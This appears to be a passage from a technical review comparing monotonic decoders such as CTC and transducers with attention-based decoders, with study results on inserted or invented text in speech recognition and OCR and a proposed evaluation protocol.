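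*Bootstrapping Transliteration with Constrained Discovery for Low-Resource Languages* (Upadhyay, Kodner and Roth, 2018) uses a pointer that marks one input character at a time to convert names into the Latin alphabet. To convert the Hindi spelling of "Thanos", the decoder starts with the pointer at the first Hindi character and writes "t", "h" and "a". It then outputs a special "step" action, which moves the pointer to the second character, and no action can move it back.

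To train this system, Upadhyay and colleagues need to know which letters belong to which character, and they take this from a separate alignment program. Wu and Cotterell (2019), in *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, avoid committing to one alignment by adding up all of them, much as CTC does. Let a_i be the place the pointer occupies when the decoder writes symbol i. Leaving out the dependence on the source and on earlier output, which every factor has, the probability of the text is

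p(y | x) = sum over alignments a of [ product over i of p(y_i | a_i) × p(a_i | a_(i−1)) ]

The second factor enforces the order. Suppose the pointer is on the third of five places, and the network's weights for the five are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The system sets the first two weights to zero and rescales the others to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first place had the largest weight, but the pointer cannot return there whatever the weights are. Wu and Cotterell call the zeros set this way "structural zeros".

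With ten input places and ten output symbols, there are 10^10 alignments in all and 92,378 that never move backwards. A program doesn't have to list them. For each output symbol and each place j, it stores the total probability of all alignments that end there:

α_i(j) = p(y_i | j) × [ sum over places k up to j of p(j | k) × α_(i−1)(k) ]

Adding up the last row gives the exact probability of a given text. This takes time proportional to the square of the input length, whereas hard attention without the order rule takes only linear time. To generate a new text, Wu and Cotterell use greedy decoding, because each symbol depends on everything written before it, which makes an exact search impractical.

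This design guarantees that the pointer visits the input characters in order, but it doesn't limit the length of the output. The pointer may stay on one character indefinitely, and the text ends only when the decoder writes an end marker. Wu and Cotterell's algorithm therefore needs a maximum output length.

### Comparison with an attention decoder

Whisper's decoder uses soft attention, so for each token it can draw on any part of the recording, including parts it has already transcribed. Because the attention weights always add up to one, the decoder receives a weighted average of the encoded audio even when the recording is silent. It stops when it selects the end marker. The 2017 comparison of speech recognizers notes that such decoders can stop too early, or never stop because they keep returning to the same frames.

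| Decoder | Movement through the input | Limit on output from T places | Depends on earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | advances at every step | U + R ≤ T | no |
| Standard transducer | stays or advances | none | yes |
| Transducer capped at m labels per frame | stays or advances | U ≤ m × T | yes |
| Monotonic transducer | advances at every step | U ≤ T, or U + R ≤ T with merging | yes |
| Hard monotonic attention | stays or moves forward | none | yes |
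| Attention decoder | anywhere | none | yes |

A separate cap on length can stop any of these decoders. CTC and the monotonic transducers add a limit that scales with the length of the recording and needs no end marker. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of systems that turn brain activity into text, describes the trade-off in the last column: conditioning on earlier output makes the text more coherent but increases the reliance on learned priors.

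The guarantee about order covers only the sequence in which the decoder uses the encoder's vectors, and each vector may carry information from anywhere in the recording. In *CTC Alignments Improve Autoregressive Translation*, Yan, Dalmia and colleagues (2022) use this freedom to train the encoder to rearrange the content before CTC turns it into text. As the dosage example showed, the order constraint also doesn't rule out any text. Its practical benefit is that it ties every label to a place in the recording, so an evaluator can look up the moment to which the system assigned a suspicious word and check whether anyone was speaking. This check relies on learned alignments, but it is still useful because Yan and colleagues report that CTC alignments in speech recognition are reliable enough for cutting recordings into segments.

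### Constraints and trained tendencies

Developers can also encourage a free generator to follow the order of the input. *On Biasing Transformer Attention Towards Monotonicity* (Rios, Amrhein and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty during training when the average position of the attention falls from one output symbol to the next. The penalty is the size of the fall divided by the length of the source. In a ten-character word, a fall from position 6 to position 4 adds a penalty of 0.2, and a rise adds none. An optional margin also penalizes attention that moves forward too slowly.

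In a transformer that converted spellings into pronunciations, the penalty reduced the measured amount of backward movement on test words from 0.073 to 0.00005. Another word could still produce a larger value, because the penalty, like any other training, does not change what the architecture permits.

Attention can satisfy a monotonicity constraint without moving through the source. When Rios and colleagues trained transformers to inflect words without a margin, meaning a required amount of forward movement, the attention settled on a single source position and stayed there for the whole output. They had to add a margin to prevent this.

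Another common method adds a CTC loss to an attention model. The two decoders share an encoder, and training minimizes a weighted sum of their losses. CTC's strict alignment can stabilize the encoder, but if the attention decoder alone produces the output, it can still add content that the input does not contain.

The result is different if CTC also takes part in writing. Yan and colleagues score a candidate text as

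P_CTC(y | x)^λ × P_attention(y | x)^(1−λ)

with λ between 0 and 1. A text that breaks the length bound has a CTC probability of zero, so its joint score is zero however much the attention decoder favours it. Joint scoring thus gives a hard limit that joint training does not, provided the software treats the zero as a zero and not as a very small number. In one version of their search, CTC proposes the labels frame by frame and the text ends with the last frame. In the other, the attention decoder leads and the system has to watch for an end marker.

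### Accuracy in character-level tasks

Researchers have tested the order rule mainly on tasks with short strings. Grapheme-to-phoneme conversion turns a spelling into a pronunciation, transliteration rewrites a name in another script, and morphological inflection produces a required form of a word, such as "uses" from "use". All three tasks mostly preserve order.

Wu and Cotterell compared three models with the same number of parameters. One used soft attention, one used hard attention that could move anywhere, and one added the structural zeros. In that order, the models mispronounced 29.3%, 29.2% and 29.0% of words, and their inflection accuracy was 92.9%, 93.8% and 94.4%. The difference between the last two models isolates the effect of the order rule, which brought a small improvement on both measures, though the share of wrong phonemes rose slightly, from 7.0% to 7.2%. Earlier monotonic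 models had done worse than unrestricted ones. Wu and Cotterell suggest this was because those models relied on a separate aligner whose mistakes they could not correct.

The rule may help more when training data is scarce. Upadhyay and colleagues' forward-moving pointer transliterated an average of 35.6% of names correctly across five languages, compared with 30.5% for soft attention. With only 500 training examples, the figures were 24.4% and 12.1%. Some of this advantage may come from the alignments that only the pointer model received during training.

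Newer networks have weakened the case for using the rule to improve accuracy. Rios and colleagues list a transformer without any order constraint at 43.4% in transliteration and 95.6% in inflection, compared with 41.2% and 94.8% for Wu and Cotterell's model. The penalty that Rios and colleagues tested raised the transliteration accuracy of recurrent networks, an older design, from 39.5% to 40.0%. It lowered a transformer's transliteration accuracy from 42.1% to 41.3% when applied to all of its attention heads, which are parallel attention mechanisms. Applying the penalty to one head per layer did less harm and helped slightly in some tasks. These experiments measured correctness but not how often a model added characters that its source did not support, so they show the rule's drawbacks better than its benefit.

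### Where the order rule does not fit

Translation often requires reordering words. Rios and colleagues tested a mild case, translating Swiss German into standard German. The two usually share their word order, but in a sentence meaning "but it was meant as compliment", the system needs the last word before the full stop to write the second or third word of the output. The unrestricted transformer's attention jumped ahead to that word, while the attention of the transformer trained with the penalty stayed on the diagonal and missed the correct alignment. Moderate penalties left translation quality roughly stable, and strong ones reduced it sharply.

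The mismatch is greater between more distant languages, and Hannun calls CTC's order assumption a "deal-breaker" for machine translation. The length bound is also a problem, because a translation can have more tokens than its source. Speech synthesis keeps the order of the text, but its output is far longer than its input, so CTC in its usual form does not suit it either.

Yan and colleagues get around both limits inside the encoder. For text translation, its first layers lengthen the sequence and its later layers rearrange it, so CTC receives something already close to the word order of the target language. CTC alone scored as much as 28% lower than attention on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, but using the two decoders together improved the results. However, lengthening the sequence also raises the limit on output length, and once the encoder has rearranged the content,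 a label's position no longer indicates which source word it came from.

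## Measuring added words in speech recognition

The length bounds of CTC and the monotonic transducers rule out very long outputs, but they still allow a short invented phrase. Only measurement can show how often a decoder adds words within those limits. However, two recognizers seldom differ only in their decoders. If one was trained on a thousand hours of audiobooks and the other on hundreds of thousands of hours of internet audio, a difference in added words could come from either the training or the design. A good test therefore uses recognizers trained on the same recordings, counts insertions separately from other errors, sorts them by kind, and includes audio with some or all of the speech missing.

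### Different decoders, same training data

Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*. They trained an attention model on the 960 hours of audiobooks in LibriSpeech and compared it with a hybrid trained on the same data. A hybrid is an older type of recognizer that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model and works through the audio frame by frame. On LibriSpeech's easier test recordings, the two had similar word error rates, 4.7% for the attention model and 5.5% for the hybrid. The researchers then ran both on 39,323 clips of everyday British conversation, recorded in the early 1990s with a lot of background noise.

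Each clip had 5 to 15 words and lasted at most 15 seconds, so a correct transcript would rarely approach 200 characters. The attention model produced at least 200 characters for 170 clips and more than 500 for some five-second clips. For one 13-second clip, it mostly repeated "hm" and "hu" while its attention kept returning to the same stretch of audio. The hybrid never output as many as 200 characters. Its transcript of that clip, "ay ay sir r e l m proposal revision", was mostly wrong but had a plausible length.

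Keung and colleagues also tested two other models trained on LibriSpeech. A transformer produced at least 200 characters for 95 clips, although its training included a CTC loss. A self-attention CTC model did so for 34 clips. The CTC model outputs at most one character per 30 milliseconds, so it can produce no more than 166 characters for a five-second clip and can reach 200 only for clips of about six seconds or longer. This limit prevented the most extreme outputs but allowed the 34 less extreme ones. The CTC model's search also used an external language model, which may have contributed to these outputs.

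Part of the attention model's problem came from its search. Each added word lowers the total probability of a candidate text, so developers often add a correction that favours longer candidates. Removing the correction reduced the 170 long outputs to 11 but raised the word error rate on LibriSpeech from 4.7% to 6.7%. A second network that predicted the right length from the audio worked better. Cutting each transcript at 1.3 times the predicted length left 10 of the 170 long outputs and did not change the LibriSpeech error rate. Digital silence and white noise did not make the attention model write garbled text, so a test on those alone would have missed the fault.

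*A Comparison of Label-Synchronous and Frame-Synchronous End-to-End Models* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, 2020) compares a transformer with a continuous integrate-and-fire (CIF) model. The CIF model gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the weights as it moves through the recording. When the total reaches 1, the decoder writes one label from the audio accumulated so far. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the first label comes at the third frame, and the surplus of 0.2 counts towards the next. Because no weight exceeds 1, the output cannot have more labels than the recording has frames. The decoder still conditions on earlier output, so the main difference is that the audio determines when the CIF model stops, while the transformer has to output an end marker.

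The two models had the same training data, similar encoders and about the same number of parameters. The transformer was slightly more accurate on three of four datasets. Dong and colleagues then joined four copies of the same utterance into one recording. The transformer's word error rate on LibriSpeech was 50.5%, compared with 3.7% for the CIF model. On a Mandarin dataset, the character error rates were 152.9% and 6.8%. Most of the transformer's errors were insertions, because it often transcribed the utterance more times than it occurred in the recording.

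On Mandarin recordings of 60 to 70 seconds, the transformer's error rate was also high, at 60.0% compared with 9.1% for the CIF model, but these errors were mainly deletions. Total error rates alone would have wrongly suggested that the transformer had the same fault on long speech as on repeated speech. In background noise, the two models performed almost equally.

### Which extra words count as fabricated

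Researchers disagree about whether loops are hallucinations. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) classes repetitive patterns such as "ay ay ay ay" as non-hallucination errors, along with words that only sound like what the speaker said. *Distil-Whisper* (2023) treats repeated sequences as hallucinations and counts duplicated five-word sequences alongside the insertion rate. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) separates hallucinations from phonetic errors by how closely the output's meaning relates to the reference. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by reporting loops and fluent inventions separately, which is also useful because fluent inventions are much harder for a reader to notice.

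*Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), which describes AssemblyAI's recognizer Universal-1, defines the fabrication rate as the number of times per hour that a transcript has at least N insertions or substitutions in a row. Setting N to 5 excludes a stray "the" but includes an invented sentence, even one that replaces real speech. On 146 hours of English speech, Universal-1 had 41% fewer such runs than Whisper large-v3 and Canary-1B, which were about equal. Universal-1 is a transducer, while the other two have attention decoders. AssemblyAI credits both the transducer and its filtering of bad training transcripts, but the test cannot separate their effects.

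*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors that Whisper and two CTC models make on altered recordings. It attributes Whisper's high error rates mainly to insertions, which come from loops or from fluent text unrelated to the speech. The CTC models mostly make substitution and deletion errors, which stay close to the affected sound.

Two of their examples show why an insertion count needs checking against the text. In one, a speaker said in Portuguese that the train had arrived ten minutes late, and Whisper output a credit to a subtitling community and a thank-you to the audience for watching. The whole transcript is fabricated, but the speaker said ten words and Whisper wrote seven, so the alignment contains seven substitutions, three deletions and no insertions. A fabrication rate with N set to 5 would normally catch this transcript.

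In the other example, a CTC model turned the three Polish words "zbiory byty obfite" into "z biory ble o bfte". This counts as three substitutions and two insertions, a word error rate of 167%, although the model only split and misspelled the words. The character error rate is 33%. One of the CTC models reached a word error rate of 171% on Portuguese, and Nafez and colleagues attribute such rates to fragments of this kind. A word error rate above 100% therefore does not by itself show that a model invented sentences.

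### Harm from invented text

Error counts don't reflect what the added words mean. Koenecke and colleagues also assessed their meaning in the 2024 study *Careless Whisper*. They ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, which includes recordings of people with aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech and language. As Zolkepli summarizes the results, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38%, or about one in 260 of all clips, were explicitly harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority.

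The rate of added words was higher for speakers with longer silent pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia. Transcripts of people with a speech disorder were therefore more likely to contain words they never said. An average over all speakers would hide this difference, so an evaluator needs to report results by group and include recordings with long pauses.

Koenecke and colleagues compared other services only on segments where Whisper had failed. Zolkepli's results show how much this selection can matter. On clips chosen because Whisper large-v3 had looped, the closely related turbo version looped only 17.2% of the time. An evaluator should therefore choose the clips before running any of the models.

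### Nine recognizers on damaged speech

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues compared nine recognizers of three kinds in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (April 2026). One was Wav2Vec2-large, a CTC model without a separate language model. Three were versions of Whisper. The other five pass encoded audio to a pretrained large language model, which writes the transcript. All nine used greedy decoding.

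Ginjala and colleagues used about 43,000 recordings from two collections. In Common Voice, volunteers read sentences aloud. In Fair-Speech, US speakers all read from the same prompts, so differences between groups cannot come from the wording. The researchers damaged the recordings by adding noise, adding reverberation, inserting silence, or replacing parts of the recording with zeros, each at three strengths. They tested nine models on both collections under all twelve conditions, for a total of 216 runs. They then sorted the words the models added into loops, function words such as "the", and content.

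Masking produced the clearest differences. The table shows the results for six of the models with 30% of each Fair-Speech recording masked. "Compression" is how much a system condenses the audio before it reaches the language model.

| Model | Decoder | Compression | Word error rate | Insertions | Share in loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | attention | – | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | attention | – | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
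| Granite-Speech-8B | large language model | high | 38.4% | 10,187 | 49–57% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | large language model | high | 43.4% | 7,689 | 49–57% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | large language model | medium | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | large language model | low | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |

The CTC model had about the same word error rate as Whisper-small, 58.9%, but loops made up less than 2% of its insertions, and more than half of its insertions were what the researchers call "phonetic garble". They conclude that loops come from the decoder, which fits the fact that CTC does not condition on its earlier output. Qwen3-ASR does, but it hardly ever looped. This feedback makes loops possible, and other features of a system determine how often they occur.

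These results also suggest that a stronger language model does not necessarily invent more. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has a full pretrained language model as its decoder, but it made 38 times fewer insertions than Whisper-small. About half of them were function words. However, Granite-Speech-8B, another system of this kind, made nearly as many insertions as Whisper-large-v3.

The factor of 38 depends heavily on loops. Without them, Whisper-small made about 7,250 insertions and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B about 1,310, a ratio of 5.5. Whisper's output was limited to 440 tokens per recording. If every loop ran to that limit and each repeated word took one token, about 100 of the 26,470 recordings would contain all of Whisper-small's loop insertions. The limit for the systems built on large language models was 256 tokens, which cut their loops shorter. A count of recordings with at least one loop would depend less on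 the limit than a count of inserted words.

Masking also makes correct answers harder to interpret. The reference presumably still contains the masked words, so a model gets credit for guessing one correctly even though part or all of the sound is gone. A strong language model may therefore score well partly because it is good at guessing missing words. To measure how often a model guesses, an evaluator can mask whole words at known positions and count any word the model writes there, right or wrong.

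### Whisper on Indian-accented speech

Whisper-large-v3 also inserted many words in undamaged recordings of speakers with an Indian accent. Its insertions amounted to 9.62% of the words in the reference, compared with 1.53% for Whisper-medium and at most 3.07% for the systems built on large language models. On US accents, its rate was 0.96%.

Of Whisper-large-v3's 495 insertions in these recordings, 213 were in loops, 236 were function words and 46 were content words. In one content error, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The boundaries between the categories are uncertain. For example, one loop repeats "the 1st day of", in which two of the four words are function words. The content category also includes words that sound like the original but are scored as insertions by the alignment. The CTC model had 60 content insertions, so it did worse than Whisper-large-v3 on that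 measure.

The Indian-accent result comes from only 511 recordings, and a few runaway transcripts may account for much of it. Ginjala and colleagues estimate Whisper-large-v3's word error rate on these recordings at 19.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.5% to 43.5%. Whisper-medium's rate of 13.2% is within that interval, so the larger model may not be worse on this accent.

When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to 75% of each recording's length, the pattern reversed. Whisper-large-v3's insertion rate fell to 2.6% for Indian accents and rose from 0.8% to 22.1% for accents from England. They take this as evidence that damage to the audio shifts errors from one group to another. It also suggests that testing under a single condition does not reliably show which speakers are most affected.

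### Training data, size and audio compression

On undamaged Fair-Speech recordings, the CTC model had the highest word error rate, at 32.15%, compared with 4.73% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and 7.79% for Whisper-large-v3. It also inserted the most words. Its insertion rate ranged from 4.5% to 8.7% across the seven ethnic groups in the collection, while no other model exceeded 4% for any group. A developer who chose this model to avoid added words would therefore have got more of them.

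This does not mean that CTC decoders insert more words in general, because the models also had different training data. Wav2Vec2-large learned to transcribe from 960 hours of LibriSpeech, while Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of varied audio. On LibriSpeech, Wav2Vec2-large had a word error rate of 1.79%, slightly better than Whisper-large-v3's 1.92%. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the CTC model's poor performance on Fair-Speech to the difference between audiobooks and mobile phone recordings, but acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the decoder from that of the training data. Keung and colleagues kept the training data the same and found fewer long outputs from CTC. The two studies are compatible if CTC prevents very long outputs and poor training produces many small errors.

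Model size has no consistent effect either. Under masking, Whisper-large-v3 made a fifth as many insertions as Whisper-small, while Granite-Speech-8B made a third more than its 2B version.

Ginjala and colleagues consider audio compression more important than the size of the language model. Among the systems built on large language models, Granite-Speech compresses the audio most and looped most, while Qwen3-ASR compresses it least and hardly looped. This is plausible, because a decoder that receives less detail about the recording has to rely more on its prior. But the evidence comes from three model families that also differ in training data. Training one system at several levels of compression would be a firmer test.

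The language models may also have seen some of the test sentences in training. Common Voice takes sentences from Wikipedia, and LibriSpeech uses books from Project Gutenberg, both common sources of training text. Ginjala and colleagues argue that memorized text could not help when masking removes the sound, and that the systems using these models kept their advantage on masked recordings. This argument is incomplete, because a model may be able to recall a known sentence from the remaining 70% of a recording.

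*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) describes two modern systems that are more closely matched. NVIDIA built both with the same type of encoder. Canary has an attention decoder, and Parakeet has a transducer that also predicts how long each token lasts. Parakeet was trained on the speech recognition part of Canary's data, about 660,000 hours, while Canary also learned to translate.

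The two had similar word error rates on clean speech, 1.92% for Parakeet and 2.18% for Canary. When the noise was about three times as powerful as the speech, the rates were 12.21% for Parakeet and 19.38% for Canary. This supports the transducer, Parakeet, but these are total error rates, and Canary could have lost words rather than added them. Across 24 European languages, Canary was more accurate, with an average word error rate of 8.1% compared with 9.7% for Parakeet. Separate insertion counts for this pair would be more informative than another comparison of unrelated models.

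### Recordings without speech

Speech-free audio is the simplest test of added words because it needs no alignment. Zolkepli's September 2026 test used 1,810 such clips: 600 of music, 42 of room tone and 1,168 of other sounds. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 97.0% of the music clips and 89.9% of the other sounds. The turbo version, which has four decoder layers instead of 32, still wrote words for 96.7% and 80.7%. Both models wrote at least a punctuation mark for every clip.

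Rates for the same model vary widely between studies. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites a finding by Barański and colleagues that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs. Most of the recordings they collected came from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. AssemblyAI found text for all 200 of the AudioSet clips it tested. Different decoding settings and different rules for what counts as text may explain much of the gap. The rate also changed with duration when Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 recordings to lengths between 1 and 30 seconds.

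Zolkepli tested only versions of Whisper. AssemblyAI's test is smaller, with 200 clips of ambient noise from each of two collections, but it includes a transducer.

| Recognizer | Decoder | Any text, AudioSet | Any text, DNC | Ten or more characters, AudioSet | Ten or more characters, DNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | attention | 100% | 99.5% | 35% | 39.5% |
| Canary-1B | attention | 100% | 100% | 1.5% | 14% |
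| Universal-1 | transducer | 10.5% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The transducer did far better, but its structure did not guarantee this. Its decoder can emit up to five tokens per frame, which leaves room for a lot of added text. AssemblyAI, which sells the model, hypothesizes that a transducer relies less on the words it has already written because the part that processes them is small.

Training can produce a similar result with an attention decoder. In Zolkepli's test, a version of Whisper retrained for Malay on data that included non-speech audio wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-musical sounds. *Less is More* (2024) reports that a smaller change, training intended to make Canary robust to noise, reduced its invented characters from 95.6 to 70.8 per minute on 48 hours of mostly speech-free audio. A low rate on silence is therefore weak evidence about a decoder's structure unless the models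 being compared were trained the same way.

Neither Zolkepli's test nor AssemblyAI's includes a CTC model. NVIDIA describes its Parakeet models, which use CTC or transducer decoders, as resilient to music and silence, but this is the developer's own claim. CTC tends to favour the blank, which is a reason to expect little text over silence, but how often it writes a word over room tone needs to be measured separately.

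### Checking that real speech survives

A recognizer can avoid adding words by writing too little. In one test, a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching", to check whether models could still transcribe them when they were real. The Malay version of Whisper recovered only 41.1% of these phrases, while Whisper large-v3 recovered 69.8%. The Malay version also wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a word or sound was repeated. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to write less in general rather than to detect silence.

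Repeated speech is a useful test because both extra and missing repetitions are wrong. Zolkepli built 1,440 clips in which a unit occurs a known number of times, then divided the number of repetitions in the transcript by the number in the audio. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 1.00 for Whisper large-v3 and 18.3 for turbo, so at least one in twenty of turbo's transcripts had about 18 times as many repetitions as the audio, or more. Word error rate on LibriSpeech does not reflect this difference, since it is 3.5% for both models.

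The measured rate of added words depends as much on the choice of recordings as on the choice of measure. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which Whisper large-v3 either repeated itself in a loop or wrote words where a speech detector found no voice. Whisper failed in one of these ways on 54.7% of AudioSet clips and 0.41% of GigaSpeech clips, although both collections draw on YouTube. GigaSpeech's developers had already cut its recordings to the parts with speech. An evaluator who uses only collections prepared this way will conclude that added words are rare.

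### A test protocol

The most direct comparison uses a model with a CTC output and an attention decoder on one shared encoder. The evaluator runs each output alone on the same recordings, without an external language model and with the same limit on output length. Because both outputs share the training recordings and the encoded audio, the decoder is the main difference between them. The speech detector that many products place before the recognizer should be off, because it would hide whether the decoder adds words during silence.

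| Recording | Correct output | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech, including long pauses | the words spoken | insertions, substitutions and deletions separately; runs of five or more errors |
| One phrase repeated a known number of times | the same number of repetitions | extra and missing repetitions |
| Speech with chosen words masked | the words still audible | any word written at a masked place |
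| Room tone, music and other sounds, at several lengths | nothing | clips with any output, clips with words, number of characters |
| Phrases the model often invents, actually spoken | the phrase | share recovered |

A person should listen to a sample of the insertions and long substitutions in each category, since the alignment can miss an invented sentence or count a fragment as an addition. The listener can also mark invented passages that could harm someone.

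The unit for statistics should be the recording rather than the inserted word, because one loop can contain hundreds of insertions. If none of n independently chosen recordings shows a fault, the 95% upper limit on the true fault rate is about 3/n. This limit is 7% for 42 clips of room tone and 0.17% for 1,810 clips. Universal-1 produced no text of ten or more characters for any of its 200 DNC clips, so its true rate of such output on similar audio could still be as high as 1.5%.

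## Reading text from images and reading text aloud

Like speech recognition, optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into text, and speech synthesis, which turns text into audio, produce output that follows the order of the source. For both tasks, developers have built systems that move through the input in order and newer free generators that don't have to. Comparing the two kinds of system can show whether the differences found in speech recognition hold more widely.

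### Two kinds of text reader

A traditional OCR system finds each line of text on the page and passes a picture of that line to a recognizer. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind from Baidu. Its recognizer reduces the picture to a single left-to-right row of vectors and applies CTC to that row. The vectors take the place of audio frames, so the same length bound holds, and a narrow picture cannot produce a long text. The recognizer can also output only characters on a fixed list. The smallest version of PP-OCRv6 leaves out about 4,000 Japanese characters to save space, so it cannot output them whatever the image shows.

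When a vision-language model reads text from an image, its architecture does not limit its output to the text in the image. Its language prior can help it read a smudged word correctly, but can also lead it to replace a clearly printed word with a more likely one.

### Printing text that makes no sense

Ordinary pages rarely show whether a system relies on the image or on its prior, because the printed word is usually also the likely one. Researchers therefore test systems on clearly printed but implausible text and count an exact copy as correct. A system that follows its prior replaces the text with something more likely. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model for reading documents. They shuffled the letters of "repeated" and printed "it won't all be eepetadr here". The model wrote "I won't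 be all expected here."

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) ran the test in Ancient Greek and Arabic on five vision-language models, three of them OCR specialists, and two traditional recognizers. Of the traditional recognizers, Kraken was trained on books like those in the study, and Tesseract mainly on synthetic or modern print. One condition shuffled the words of each sentence, and another scrambled the letters across words while keeping each word's length. The researchers measured the character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts characters. The table compares the median error on ordinary scans with the median rise when the letters were scrambled.

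| System | Type | Ordinary error, Greek | Ordinary error, Arabic | Rise with scrambled letters, Greek | Rise with scrambled letters, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | traditional | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.79 points | 2.53 points |
| Tesseract | traditional | 7.5% | 24.6% | 6.05 | 5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | vision-language | 4.1% | 15.4% | 12.61 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | vision-language | 6.7% | 20.8% | 12.62 | 23.56 |
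| olmOCR-2-7B | vision-language | 6.4% | 10.5% | 17.09 | 11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | vision-language | 5.1% | 11.3% | 16.85 | 10.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language | 8.0% | 17.6% | 42.45 | 26.24 |

Across both languages, scrambling letters raised the error by 10.55 to 42.45 points for the vision-language models and by 2.53 to 6.05 points for the traditional recognizers. Shuffling whole words changed no system's median by more than 1.65 points, so the prior seems to affect spelling much more than sentence structure.

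Some of the rise may come from difficulty reading unfamiliar letter sequences rather than from repairing them. The traditional recognizers had a milder form of the same problem, since an encoder can also learn a prior. Scrambling Arabic text also changes how the page looks, because Arabic letters change shape with their neighbours. The researchers measured these changes and found that they did not consistently explain the loss of accuracy.

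Karamolegkou and colleagues also measured how much the wrong words depended on the image by comparing each token's log probability with and without it. For whole-word errors on real Greek pages, the median difference was 0.17 for olmOCR-2-7B and 1.97 for Qwen3-VL-8B. In natural logarithms, the image made the wrong token about 1.2 times as likely in the first model and about seven times as likely in the second. Many of olmOCR's wrong words were thus close to guesses from context, but the image contributed a good deal to Qwen's, so a fluent wrong word does not prove that a model ignored the page.

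### How much the decoder gets to see

DeepSeek-OCR can encode the same page at several levels of detail, which allows a cleaner test of compression than Ginjala and colleagues' comparison of speech recognizers, which also differed in their training. Liang and colleagues printed 112 English pages with some words replaced by absurd ones of similar shape, such as "Squeaker" for "Speaker". The decoder depended more on the text making sense when it received less from the image. The model's average precision fell by about 11 points in its smallest mode, 4 points in the next and less than 1 point in the most detailed of the three.

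The researchers then printed random letters, so the prior could not help predict them. Precision fell from 88.0% to 19.8% in the smallest mode and from 97.9% to 61.7% in the most detailed mode. The precision of PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%.

Results varied widely among the free generators. The largest version of Qwen2.5-VL fell from 98.7% to 56.8%, while the larger version of MonkeyOCR fell only from 97.4% to 80.0%. A traditional design did not guarantee a good result. MinerU, which Liang and colleagues also class as a traditional pipeline, scored below 10% even on ordinary text because its detector treated the whole page as a single block.

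Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination". Calling this hallucination goes too far, because a model that uses context to read an unclear word correctly has added nothing that isn't on the page. The model did fabricate text when the researchers fitted about 8,000 tokens of a story into one image. It wrote that the text was "a placeholder for an image".

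### Baidu's test of invented text

Zhang and colleagues tested PP-OCRv6 on images with deliberate misspellings, non-standard characters and repeated characters. The medium version gave correct output without invented text for 93.2% of the images. The four general-purpose models in the test scored 85.0% (Kimi-K2.6), 80.6% (Qwen3-VL-235B), 78.0% (GPT-5.5) and 72.6% (MiniMax-M3).

Baidu built both the system and the benchmark, and it left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of this test despite including it in its main accuracy comparisons. The score probably also reflects ordinary misreading as well as invention, so a system that reads better overall would score higher. The smallest version of PP-OCRv6 was slightly less accurate than Qwen3-VL-235B on Baidu's general benchmark (73.5% compared with 74.9%) but scored higher on the invented-text test (86.8% compared with 80.6%). This comparison is better evidence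 for an effect of the decoder than the 93.2% score, though the two systems also had different training data.

Zhang and colleagues describe the absence of hallucination as an advantage of specialized systems, but the medium version still failed on 6.8% of the images. CTC does not prevent such failures, because a corrected spelling is usually about as long as the misspelling and so fits within the length bound.

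PP-OCRv6 may also have learned some prior about which text is likely. During training, its encoder is shared with a second decoder, which Zhang and colleagues call an "implicit language model". They remove this decoder before use, but the encoder keeps what it learned. In a test on a smaller training set, training with the second decoder raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.2%.

### Ordinary accuracy and rare failures

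Neither kind of reader is consistently more accurate on ordinary scans. In Karamolegkou and colleagues' results, Kraken and LightOnOCR-1B tie in Greek at 4.1% error, and Tesseract has the highest error in Arabic. Kraken transcribed 53% of Greek lines perfectly, compared with 27% for LightOnOCR-1B and 21% for Tesseract. Kraken's strong results probably owe much to its training on similar books.

The kinds of error differ more clearly. Only the vision-language models got stuck in loops, added markup such as HTML tags, or wrote Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines. These failures were rare. Depending on the model, loops affected 0.1% to 1.5% of Arabic lines, and Latin letters affected 0.1% to 2.7%. In Greek, only one model looped, on one page out of 90.

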